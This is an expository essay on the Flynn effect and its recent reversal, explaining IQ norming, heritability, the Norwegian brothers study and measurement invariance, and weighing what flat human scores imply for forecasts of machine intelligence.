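# The Flynn effect and the limits of human and machine intelligence

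## The question and the terms it needs

The Flynn effect is the rise in average intelligence test scores from one generation to the next. It is named after James Flynn (1934–2020), a researcher at the University of Otago in New Zealand who documented it in more than two dozen countries. For most of the twentieth century, scores rose by about three points a decade. Since the 1990s the rise has slowed in several rich countries, and in some of them scores have dropped, which researchers call the reverse Flynn effect. Meanwhile, machine capability has kept growing along with the hardware. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute (the computation available, multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Some forecasters think human and machine intelligence differ in kind because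 human minds depend on a brain of fixed size, speed and energy supply, while engineers can enlarge, speed up and copy the hardware that machines run on. Whether test scores support that view depends on what they measure.

### How test publishers make an IQ score

Someone who sits an intelligence test first gets a raw score, such as the number of items right. That number means little alone, since the publisher could have written easier or harder items. So the publisher gives the test to a representative sample of people at one date, a step known as norming. The sample's average becomes 100, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average, becomes 15. Everyone who takes the test afterwards gets a place on that scale:

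IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation

Suppose the norming sample gets 40 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 items. Each extra item is then worth two IQ points, so a person with 55 items right scores 130, which about 2 percent of people reach. Roughly two-thirds of the sample falls between 85 and 115.

An IQ score is a ranking with no true zero, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. The publisher resets the average to 100 with each new edition, so a population could become far more or less able and still average 100 on a newly normed test. Researchers can detect a rise only by giving an old test to a new sample.

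Researchers therefore give the same people two editions of a test. Say a group averages 100 on a new edition and 108 on one that the publisher normed 25 years earlier. The group matches today's norming sample and beats the older sample by 8 points, so the gain is 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 points a decade. In the invented figures above, people now get 44 items right on the old test where their predecessors got 40. Practice can distort the comparison, since children who take the same test twice usually gain five or six points the second time, so a careful study has half the group start with the old edition. Some European armies avoid the problem of new norms because they have kept their conscripts' raw scores.

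It is harder to decide what those four extra items mean. *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, an article by the journalist Tim Folger in Scientific American, reports that the psychologist David Hambrick ran the trend backwards and found that the average Briton of 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 1990. Hambrick says a person with that score could not have followed the rules of cricket, which is an absurd conclusion about the average Briton. Whatever rose therefore cannot have been all that people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

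The same problem arises when anyone uses IQ to measure a machine's intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) examines the proposal that an AI system with an IQ of 130 is about as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 130. It objects that the measure centres on humans and that its defenders have never adequately explained the Flynn effect. Another problem is that norming samples contain only people, so a machine's IQ gives its rank relative to people, and the scale doesn't extend beyond the range of scores in the sample.

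Genewein and colleagues instead use the Legg–Hutter score, which defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The score doesn't depend on a human sample, but no computer can calculate it exactly, so they use it as a guide and describe actual machines by comparing them with people. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of the median person today. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They specify a date because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, so the human level changes over time. Test publishers fix a date for the same reason.

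### Differences between people and changes over time

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children with good marks in one school subject tended to have good marks in the others. Similarly, people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Factor analysis condenses the correlations between tests into a single variable, called the general factor or g, and shows how strongly each test correlates with it.

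Flynn's lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect* draws a paradox from this. Within one generation, g, the general factor, seems to bind together the subtests of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard test, but over time scores on those subtests rise independently of one another. Part of the explanation is that a correlation does not change when everyone's score on one test rises by the same amount. A generation can therefore gain ten points on one subtest and none on the next while every correlation stays the same. Because g describes how people compare with one another, it cannot by itself show whether everyone has improved.

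It is also unclear whether g means anything beyond the human range. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed on his blog an argument that g might measure something that would still make sense well above the highest human score, because it accounts for much of the variation on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with the thickness of the brain's cortex. This is possible, but statisticians extract g from differences among people, and a machine that writes excellent software but misreads a simple picture does not have the pattern of strengths found in people.

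Psychologists also divide ability into two broad kinds, following a proposal that Raymond Cattell made in 1941. Fluid ability is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of geometric patterns. Crystallised ability is acquired knowledge and vocabulary. According to Scientific American, most of the gains on the Wechsler children's test came from two subtests of abstract reasoning, while vocabulary and arithmetic hardly moved, even though one would expect a century of longer schooling to raise crystallised ability most. Pooled studies from many countries show a smaller difference, with crystallised ability rising about half as much as fluid ability. The gains on abstract tests are awkward because psychologists designed those tests to be free of culture and to measure an innate capacity. Flynn concluded that people had become more used to classifying things and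 to taking hypothetical questions seriously, without any increase in raw brainpower. If so, scores may level off only because these habits have spread to nearly everyone they are going to reach, not because the brain has reached its limit.

Heritability causes more confusion than any other term in this subject. It is the share of the differences among people in one population at one time that goes with genetic differences. In the simplest model each person's score is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part that vary independently, and then

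heritability = variance of the genetic part ÷ variance of the scores

*SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), cites a study that attributed about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence to common genetic variants. High heritability is compatible with large gains in the average, and it does not show where those gains would stop. If the environmental part of everyone's score rose by 8 points, both variances in the formula would stay the same, so heritability would remain one half while the average rose by 8. Height runs strongly in families, yet Americans are about 10 centimetres taller on average than they were before 1900.

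### What "limit" can mean

Folger asks in Scientific American whether there is a natural limit "to the Flynn effect and to human intelligence". One limit could be reached without the other, so it helps to have separate names for the different things "limit" can mean.

Present attainment is what people achieve now, with the schools, diets and habits they have. A plateau in test scores is a plateau in present attainment. Flynn compared minds with the cars of 1900, which were slow because the roads were bad. Their speeds would have shown very little about what an engine could do.

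The genome's reach is what people with today's human genomes could achieve in the best possible environment. Nobody has observed it, because nobody has raised a generation in such an environment. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom as saying that interventions such as better nutrition offer modest gains, whereas genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. On that view, people with new combinations of existing genetic variants could exceed the genome's reach without having a new kind of brain.

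The neural limit is the most that a brain built of neurons could achieve in any species. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* collects evidence that such a limit exists. Packing smaller neurons closer together could improve a brain, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, become too noisy to use at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the human cortex are close to that size.

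The genome's reach and the neural limit are both biological limits, meaning that the body sets them and schooling, health and tools do not change them. Present attainment may be at the genome's reach or far below it. Flat scores, however long they last, therefore show that people can do at least this well, but not how much better they could do.

On the machine side, "no limit" has a strong reading and a weak one. The strong reading is that machine intelligence could grow without bound, which the forecasters who draw the contrast do not believe. The weak reading is that no limit lies near the human level, and one can hold it without knowing where the limits are. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) held the weak view, accepting that physics limits both speed and intelligence but arguing that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near what physics permits. *Superintelligence 5*, from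 the same reading group, reports Bostrom's view that nobody knows how smart a biological or synthetic mind could be, but that one can still be confident that synthetic minds could go much further.

### The argument in premises

With those distinctions in hand, the forecasting argument runs as follows.

1. Better environments raise human test scores only up to a point.
2. The design of the human brain fixes that point.
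3. Machine hardware is free of the constraints on that design.
4. Therefore machines need not stop near the human level.

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He wrote that the skull and the body's energy budget limit the number of neurons, and slow nerve signals limit the size of a brain that can work as a single unit, whereas computer hardware can grow "up to very high physical limits". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that machines could get near the limits of physics in every respect in which the brain falls short of them. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They doubt that AI would level off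 around the human level, but they apply that judgement mainly to groups of AI systems working together. The qualification matters because a million cooperating copies could outperform any person even if no single copy did. People also cooperate, but their numbers grow slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in the supply of effective human researchers at 4 percent a year at most.

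None of these writers rests the case for machines on IQ scores, and none needs to, because a renewed rise in scores would not change how fast transistors are. The claims about environment and the brain's design concern the human side of the comparison. They affect how wide the gap could become and whether people could narrow it, but the conclusion about machines doesn't depend on them. It does depend on an assumption missing from the list, that extra hardware yields extra ability. Genewein and colleagues treat this as the main uncertainty about scaling. They point out that simply giving a brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently.

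Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Test records, and trials and natural experiments on schooling and nutrition, bear on whether better environments stop raising scores. (A natural experiment uses a rule, reform or accident that exposed some people to a change and not others, much as random assignment would.) A plateau in scores supports the premise only if conditions kept improving. If schooling got worse, or the test items went out of date, the plateau has another explanation. This step also needs statistical analyses of which abilities rose, since a ceiling on a test-taking skill would be of little interest.

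Genetics and brain measurements help show whether the brain's design sets the stopping point, and studies of culture and tools show how far people can get around it. Machine learning adds a complication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes human brains as "drastically undertrained", meaning that by the standards engineers apply to artificial networks, a brain has room for far more learning than one lifetime provides. If so, lack of experience would limit intelligence before brain size did. That limit would still be partly biological, because human lives are short, but a larger brain would do little to raise it.

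The evidence for the premise about hardware consists of calculations that compare neurons with transistors. Some philosophers reject this comparison. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) names John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong sceptics who hold that intelligence arises only from biological evolution and that "artificial intelligence" is therefore a misnomer. This is a serious position about what minds are, but it has less force against a forecast about performance, since a machine that designs a better drug has done so whether or not anyone calls the machine intelligent.

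The most direct test of the conclusion is how well machines perform and what theory implies about their limits. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have already gone well past human ability in their domains, and Genewein and colleagues judge current general models superhuman in many respects. Whether machines will surpass people at nearly everything people do is still disputed.

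## What a century of test records shows

### How Flynn found the gains

In 1981 Flynn was studying the mental tests of the American armed forces and wanted to know whether they agreed with ordinary IQ tests. The manuals for the Wechsler and Stanford–Binet, the standard American IQ tests, had no figures on this. They did have tables comparing each new edition with the previous one, because publishers gave both editions to the same people to check that the scores matched. Flynn recalls in *Searching for Justice* that those people always scored higher on the older edition. The earlier example of an 8-point gap over 25 years comes from the Wechsler children's tests normed in 1947–48 and 1972.

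The Harvard Educational Review found this evidence fragmentary and unconvincing, so Flynn searched for every study in which one group had taken two or more of these tests. He found 73, with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48, and published the results in Psychological Bulletin in 1984. White Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978 (quoted in Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect*). The rate was about 0.3 points a year, roughly the same in every period and at every age.

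Yet scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American colleges use for admissions, fell during the last two decades of the period. Flynn thought it absurd that schools could have deteriorated fast enough to cancel out such a large gain in intelligence.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor, also had doubts. He wanted samples that covered whole populations, such as all the men called up for military service, and raw scores from tests that had not changed. He wanted adults to be tested, since today's children might reach their peak earlier than their parents did but end up no higher. He also wanted tests with little cultural content, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, where the test-taker finds the missing piece of a geometric pattern. Both Jensen and Flynn expected no gains on Raven's.

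Flynn wrote to every country that had a military testing programme or a testing organisation. The Dutch figures arrived in November 1984, and in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* Flynn calls them "a bombshell in my letterbox". His second paper, in 1987, covered 14 countries. The best data came from the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Norway, whose armies had tested nearly all young men on matrix tests between 1952 and 1982. All but Norway gained 18 to 20 points a generation. The pooled scores of the four countries rose about 6 points a decade, twice the American rate, on the kind of test where both men had expected no gain. Norway kept pace until 1968 and then slowed to 7.5 points a generation, so gains were shrinking in at least one rich country long before anyone spoke of a reversal.

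Flynn never took the Dutch figures at face value. He imagined a teacher with an IQ of 110 who taught in the Netherlands for 30 years. In 1952 she would have been brighter than three-quarters of her senior students, by 1967 she would have been level with them, and by 1982 three-quarters of them would have been brighter than her. He doubted that any Dutch teacher had experienced this.

### The pooled record from 1909

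The familiar rate of three points a decade came from American data alone. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) collected all the data they could find from elsewhere, which came to 271 independent samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid ability, 0.30 on spatial tests, 0.28 on full test batteries and 0.21 on tests of crystallised ability. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.76 points a year to a gain of 1.98, but about nine in ten were gains. Adults gained more than children, which counts against Jensen's idea that people were only maturing sooner. However, 83 of the samples consisted of patients, such as people with learning disabilities, who may not have followed the general trend.

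The rise was uneven. Pietschnig and Voracek used joinpoint regression, a method for finding the years when a trend changes slope, and found five periods for each kind of ability.

| Fluid ability | Points a year | Crystallised ability | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
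| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

Gains in fluid intelligence halved after 1985, and gains in crystallised intelligence almost stopped after 1987. Crystallised gains had also stopped from 1937 to 1948, but they then resumed at a faster rate than before, so the earlier halt did not mean that people had reached their limit. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that wartime hunger and stress held scores down, though they did not test this directly. The later halt had lasted 24 years by the end of their data, with no sign of a recovery.

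*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a later conference abstract from a group at the University of Vienna, summarises more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025, from over 2 million people. The group sorted the tests by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which divides mental ability into broad abilities and many narrow ones. Depending on the narrow ability, scores changed by between a loss of 0.11 points a year and a gain of 0.30. An average over all abilities therefore hides gains in some and losses in others, and it depends on the mix of tests.

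The group also found that many of the comparisons lacked measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal underlying ability get equal scores whatever their generation. A vocabulary test full of outdated words fails this condition, because young people will score lower even if their vocabulary is as large as their parents' was. When a test fails it, a change in scores may partly reflect a change in how well the test suits the people taking it.

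### Where scores have slowed or fallen

Denmark has given its conscripts the same 78 questions since 1957. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) covers the 1.56 million men born from 1940 to 2000 who came before a draft board, with the average for men born in 1940 set to 100. The average rose by 3.8 points over the birth years of the 1940s, 2.5 over the 1950s, 1.3 over the 1960s and 0.3 over the 1970s. It peaked at 108.9 for men born in 1980, then fell by 0.6 points over the birth years of the 1980s and 1.3 over the 1990s.

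Hegelund and colleagues had complete scores only for men born up to 1958 or from 1987 on, so they fitted a curve to both groups and used it to estimate scores for the years between, where the peak lies. Earlier Danish studies with partial data also found that scores stopped rising with men born around 1979, so the peak is probably real, but its height is an estimate.

The evidence for the decline is weaker. Among men born in the 1990s, actual scores dropped by 0.4 points from one cohort to the next, then by a full point when the army moved the test from paper to computer, and then stayed flat. But the share of men whom the army excused in advance on health grounds grew from 13 percent to around 20 percent. Those men would probably have scored below average, so the average for all men may have fallen even while the recorded scores stayed flat.

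For the United States, the largest recent study and the newest edition of the main adult test suggest different trends. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues at Northwestern University analysed the scores of 394,378 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. According to ScienceAlert, scores fell on matrix reasoning and on letter and number series, hardly changed on verbal reasoning, and rose on a task that involves mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 22 and among the less educated. The participants were not a random sample, so a change in who visits such a website could produce a trend by itself. But it would have to be an unusual change to lower some scores and raise others, and the overall decline appeared in both men and women and at every level of education.

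The fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) uses two studies from its manual in which Americans took both the WAIS-5 and an older test, with half of each group taking the older test first. One study had 186 people aged 16 to 90, and the other had 98 sixteen-year-olds. Both showed a gain of 1.2 points a decade, less than half the 2.6 to 2.8 points that the same method had given for the previous edition. Because the 186 people's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.92, the sampling error for that group is only about half a point a decade either way. For the sixteen-year-olds it is about 1.5 points either way, so the exact agreement between the studies is partly luck.

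Age may account for some of the disagreement. Winter and colleagues describe a study by Platt and colleagues of more than 10,000 American adolescents, in which scores on a matrix test rose by 2.3 points a decade at age 13 and fell by about 1.6 at age 18. This would fit Jensen's old suspicion that young people now peak earlier. But the data came from a survey of psychiatric disorders, and in the pooled record adults gained more than children, so the pattern is at most local.

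The sharpest contradiction comes from German-speaking countries. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population*, compared representative samples totaling 19,474 German 15-year-olds from 2012, 2018 and 2022. Each pupil had 14 minutes to identify the next two shapes in each of 16 geometric sequences. Scores fell by 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade. At least 70 percent of the drop came before 2018, so the pandemic cannot have been the main cause.

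Pupils answered on paper in 2012 and on a computer in 2018 and 2022, so the drop, like the sudden one in Denmark, coincided with a change of format. Oberleiter and colleagues checked for measurement invariance, found that the items worked in the same way in all three years, and concluded that ability really fell. Their check would detect whether the switch to a screen made some items harder than others, but not whether it made the whole test harder, because that looks the same as a drop in ability. The format stayed the same between 2018 and 2022, so the small decline over those years, 1.5 to 2.8 points a decade, is the safer finding.

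Fuchs (2025), in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, found a rise of about 4 points a decade on Raven's matrices between 2001 and 2024, in four representative German-speaking samples totalling 1,223 people. All of the gain came after 2011, when the German pupils were losing ground on a very similar task. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, also report rising scores, in Austria between 2005 and 2018. Their estimates of 8.6 to 14.8 points a decade are so high that they advise readers to trust only the direction, as Fuchs notes. With around 300 people in each of Fuchs's samples, chance alone is unlikely to turn a fall of 5 points into a rise of 4. More likely, the samples differ in ways nobody has measured, or the two tests require different skills.

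Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Fuchs's review lists declines in Finland and Estonia and a slowdown to 1.7 points a decade among Spanish students. Researchers reported a decline in France, but others found a gain after correcting for outdated test items. In several poorer countries, scores are rising faster than they ever did in the United States, with fluid intelligence scores increasing by 7 to 8 points a decade in Sudan and by 9.4 in Libya. Fuchs concludes that most reports of a reversal have flawed methods or cover only one country or one ability, though he does not rule out a global decline.

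### School results are a separate record

The newest large body of test data comes from PISA, the survey of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In 2025 it covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The OECD (2026) reports the lowest averages on record in reading and mathematics. Across its member countries, reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores fell by 22. Science scores declined before 2022 and then held steady. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* equates a year of schooling with about 20 points, so students in 2025 were more than a year behind those of 2015 in reading and mathematics.

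The standard deviation of PISA scores is around 100 points, so the fall in reading is equivalent to about 4 points on an IQ scale. That is close to the loss among German pupils, but the two declines may not reflect the same change. PISA measures what students have learned and can apply, and achievement can fall while IQ rises, as happened in the American data Flynn first examined. The PISA results are better evidence about schooling, particularly whether conditions for learning kept improving, than about intelligence.

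School closures during the pandemic apparently did not cause all of the decline in PISA scores. Mathematics scores fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the closures. They fell by another 9 points by 2025, long after schools had reopened, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores unexpectedly fell more among students from well-off homes (20 points) than among disadvantaged students (4 points).

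### The Norwegian brothers

One possible explanation for falling scores is biological. If people with low scores have more children than people with high scores, and part of the difference in scores is genetic, genes that favor high scores become slightly less common with each generation. Researchers call this dysgenic fertility. On this view, the genetic decline had been going on for a long time, but better schools and nutrition masked it until those improvements stopped.

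Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, economists at the Ragnar Frisch Centre in Oslo, tested the idea in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Norway tests nearly all young men for military service, and its population registers record their parents and brothers. Bratsberg and Rogeberg linked the two sets of records for men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose up to the 1975 birth cohort and then fell.

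Their method relies on the fact that full brothers each inherit a random half of each parent's genes. One brother may get better genes than the other, but being born later doesn't make the younger one more likely to get worse genes. So if a population's scores fall because lower-scoring families are having more children, the decline will appear in comparisons between families but not between brothers.

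In symbols, a man's score can be written as a sum:

score = family level + effect of birth order + effect of birth year + chance

Subtracting the older brother's score from the younger's removes the family level, which includes everything the two share, such as their parents' genes, income and education:

younger − older = difference in birth order + difference in birth year + chance

Suppose average scores are falling by 0.3 points a year and two brothers are born four years apart. If the decline is due entirely to a changing mix of families, the younger brother should trail the older only by the usual gap between first and second sons. If the cause affects everybody, he should trail by another 1.2 points.

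In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg (2019) explains that he and Rogeberg measured the trend between families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year. To measure the trend within families, they first used all the brothers in the data and adjusted for birth order and a family average. Scores within families also rose until around the 1975 birth cohort and then fell, but the fall was noticeably smaller than the one between families. Taken alone, that difference would have left room for a genetic contribution.

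Bratsberg and Rogeberg then narrowed the data to families whose first two children were boys, which let them correct for three distortions. First, a boy with a very high score has usually been lucky in ways his brother will not be, so brothers of high scorers tend to score closer to the average. Second, the disadvantage of being born second may have changed over the years, for instance as more younger sons finished high school. Third, more men had no score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the recorded averages were too high. After these corrections, the trend within families matched the trend between families. They also found that low-scoring men had fewer children than others.

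This comparison of brothers is the strongest evidence in the record about the cause of a decline, because it could have confirmed an explanation that people had proposed for decades. It also rules out immigration as the main cause, since full brothers have the same origins. An earlier Danish study by Hegelund and colleagues also found no sign that fertility, older parents or migration had lowered scores in Denmark.

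The comparison doesn't identify what did lower the scores. It can't even show that young Norwegians reason less well, because an outdated test would lower a younger brother's score just as a worse school would. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of military testing, notes that the Norwegian decline began sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. It cites researchers who blame outdated word lists and reliance on devices for arithmetic.

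### What a plateau can show

When average scores stop rising, the influences on them may have stopped changing, or two large changes may be cancelling each other out. At least four explanations are possible, and their predictions differ somewhat.

The causes of the rise may already have had most of their effect. Once every child finishes school and has enough to eat, more schooling and food would raise scores little. If so, the gains should shrink gradually, the lowest scorers should catch up with the rest, and scores should keep rising in countries where the rise began later. The evidence fits much of this. The Danish gains tapered off over four decades, the standard deviation of Danish scores fell from 15 to 12.2 between the cohorts of 1940 and 1980, and scores are now rising fastest in countries such as Sudan and Libya.

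Identifying those causes from the same records is much harder. Among the Danish cohorts up to 1980, average IQ correlated with average height at 0.97 and with average years of education at 0.99. These correlations aren't decisive, because height and education both rose over the same forty years as IQ, and the calendar year alone would correlate with average IQ at about 0.95.

A second possible explanation is the test's maximum score. The Danish test has a maximum of 78, so as more men approach it, the average must rise more slowly even if ability keeps rising. Scores would then bunch at the top, with a long tail below. The Danish scores have developed such a tail, and their standard deviation had shrunk to 10 by the cohort of 2000. The maximum may have helped to slow the rise, but it cannot make the average fall, and Fuchs notes that earlier researchers looked for this effect in the Danish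 decline and ruled it out.

Worsening conditions can also stop scores from rising and, unlike a maximum score, can make them fall. The PISA results make this explanation plausible for the past decade. But those results are too recent to explain the decline in Norway, which began with men born in 1975, who reached conscription age in the early 1990s.

The remaining explanation is a biological ceiling, which the forecasting argument needs. If people were nearing the limit set by their genes, those with the best schools, food and health care should reach it first and stay there while everyone else caught up. Scores should level off on tests that still have room at the top, even as conditions keep improving, and should not rise again later. No study in the record shows this whole pattern. The Danish curve has the right shape up to 1980, but it would look the same if schooling and nutrition had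 largely stopped improving. Crystallised scores worldwide stalled for eleven years around the Second World War, and Fuchs's matrix scores stalled for ten years after 2001, but both then rose again.

The declines count against a ceiling as the explanation for the most recent scores, because reaching a ceiling would stop scores from rising but would not make them fall. The full drop among Norwegian men born after 1975 also appears between brothers with the same parents, so a change in the gene pool did not cause it. Those men therefore scored lower than people with the same genes had already scored on Norway's tests. Men born in 1975 could still, by coincidence, have scored close to the highest their genes allowed, and conscription scores cannot show whether they did.

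## Statistical analyses of what rose

The comparison of Norwegian brothers did not settle whether young men were reasoning less well or the questions suited them less. The long rise in scores is ambiguous in the same way, since people may have gained in general ability or become better at a few kinds of question. Statisticians try to separate these possibilities by examining how subtest scores change relative to one another.

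### How a total can rise while general ability stays the same

Most of these analyses start from a model with a single factor, in which a person's score on each subtest is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Ability here means the general factor, measured in standard deviations from the older generation's average. The loading is how many points one standard deviation of ability adds to the subtest score. The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, the older generation's average. If practice or familiar wording raises everyone's score on one subtest, that subtest's intercept goes up. The error covers whatever else makes one person's score differ from another's.

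Take an invented test with three parts, each with an intercept of 20 points. The loadings are 4 for figures, 5 for words and 5 for arithmetic. The parents' generation averages 60 points in total and their children average 67. Two quite different histories lead to that total:

| Average score | Figures | Words | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Children, if ability rose by half a standard deviation | 22 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 67 |
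| Children, if only the figures intercept rose, by 7 points | 27 | 20 | 20 | 67 |

A rise in general ability raises the score on every subtest in proportion to that subtest's loading on the general factor. If children have only learned how figure puzzles work, their scores rise on the figure-puzzle subtest alone. Both changes can produce the same total score, and therefore the same IQ.

Researchers look for the difference by testing measurement invariance, which has four levels. Each level in this table adds one requirement to those of the levels above it.

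| Level | What must be the same in both generations | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests go with which factor | The broad pattern only |
| Weak | The loadings | How widely ability varies |
| Strong | The intercepts | Average ability |
| Strict | The spread of the errors | Average scores and their spread, directly |

Claims about a rise or fall in average ability need strong invariance. The claim that an AI model's score on a human test means what a person's score means would also need it. To test for strong invariance, researchers first let the two generations have different loadings and intercepts. They then force these to be equal and see how much worse the model fits the data. Andrzejewski and colleagues accepted the stricter model if an index of fit that normally runs from 0 to 1 changed by no more than 0.01. When only some subtests fail, researchers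 can let those subtests' intercepts differ and compare the generations on the rest, but they have to assume that the other intercepts stayed the same.

### Which tests failed the check

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested for measurement invariance in five data sets. Three were new Dutch data sets from the Wechsler adult test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), and two were published results from Estonia and Denmark, which they reanalysed. They concluded that invariance between generations was untenable. Some subtests had uniform bias, a shift in the intercept in the model above, which means that people from one generation scored higher than equally able people from the other at every level of ability.

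Norway provides cleaner evidence because its armed forces have given conscripts the same test every year since 1954. The test covers figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined which parts produced the rise and fall in scores. Scores rose until 1993, when men born around 1975 were tested, and the gains came mainly from the matrices. The later losses came mainly from the word and mathematics tests. Nordmo and colleagues attribute neither trend to the general factor, and they warn against using the scores to track changes over time without accounting for changes in the test itself.

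The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux writes in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the loadings in Nordmo and colleagues' data changed from cohort to cohort, so the data failed even the test of weak invariance. Whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal, the model fitted unacceptably badly. RiotIQ, a company that sells an IQ test, reports in its summary *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* that mathematics scores ended up below their 1957 level, while matrix scores held steady. It adds that Nordmo and colleagues blame outdated vocabulary, as earlier researchers did, and a move in Norwegian schools from calculating by hand to teaching mathematical concepts.

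The plateau in scores on the matrices subtest may partly reflect a shortage of hard puzzles. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024) found in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* that the Norwegian matrices generally measure high scorers imprecisely, so the test could miss further gains among them.

An American study with a richer set of subtests reached a less one-sided result. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Louisville Twin Study, which tested 1,187 children repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15. The testing ran from 1957 to 1999 and covered three editions of the Wechsler children's test, so the paper could look for the Flynn effect both between birth dates and between editions. It found the effect in both comparisons.

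They then asked whether general ability could account for the gains, using a model that Nordmo and colleagues also used in some form. It gives birth date a direct path to a subtest, alongside the path through general ability. Leaving out the term for the edition of the test, it reads:

score = intercept + loading × ability + direct effect × birth date + error

A subtest with a direct effect of zero rose exactly as much as its loading predicts, and one with a positive direct effect rose more.

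With every direct effect set to zero, general ability rose by 3.1 IQ points a decade. But when Giangrande and colleagues freed the direct effects one subtest at a time, they found that eight of the eleven subtests had risen either more or less than their loadings predicted, in comparisons of birth dates, editions or both. Coding, in which children copy symbols against the clock, gained about 3 points a decade more than predicted. Vocabulary gained about 3 points a decade less than predicted, so it hardly rose.

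The figure of 3.1 points is weak evidence that general ability rose. The model that produced it assumes that every subtest gained in proportion to its loading, which the later results contradict. The single-factor model also fit the data poorly, with a fit index of about 0.62 where the usual minimum is 0.95. Giangrande and colleagues attribute this partly to the Wechsler subtests forming verbal and non-verbal groups, which a single factor does not capture. The deviations from the model are more informative, with non-verbal subtests tending to gain more than their loadings predicted and verbal ones less, much as in Norway before 1993.

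### Whether abilities are coming apart

A group at the University of Vienna has also looked at whether the positive correlations among mental tests, which psychologists call the positive manifold, have weakened. They should weaken if people now specialise more, because being good at one kind of problem would then predict less about how people do on others.

In *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, Oberleiter, Fries and colleagues (2024) compared representative German-speaking samples from 2005 and 2024, with 1,267 people in all. Scores rose on all six subtests, by the equivalent of 3 to 19 IQ points, but the share of the variation in scores that a single factor could explain fell by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points. Andrzejewski and colleagues found a smaller drop in this share among 1,392 Austrians, from 90.8 percent in 2005 to 89.2 percent in 2018,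 which chance could easily have produced.

The Vienna group explains its idea with a decathlon. An athlete who trains only for the javelin at first gains points overall, but the javelin result predicts results in the other nine events less well. As the javelin gains shrink and the neglected events get worse, the total stalls and then falls. The group suggests that a similar process over generations explains recent reports of falling IQ. Its own samples haven't reached that stage, since scores on every subtest were still rising in 2024.

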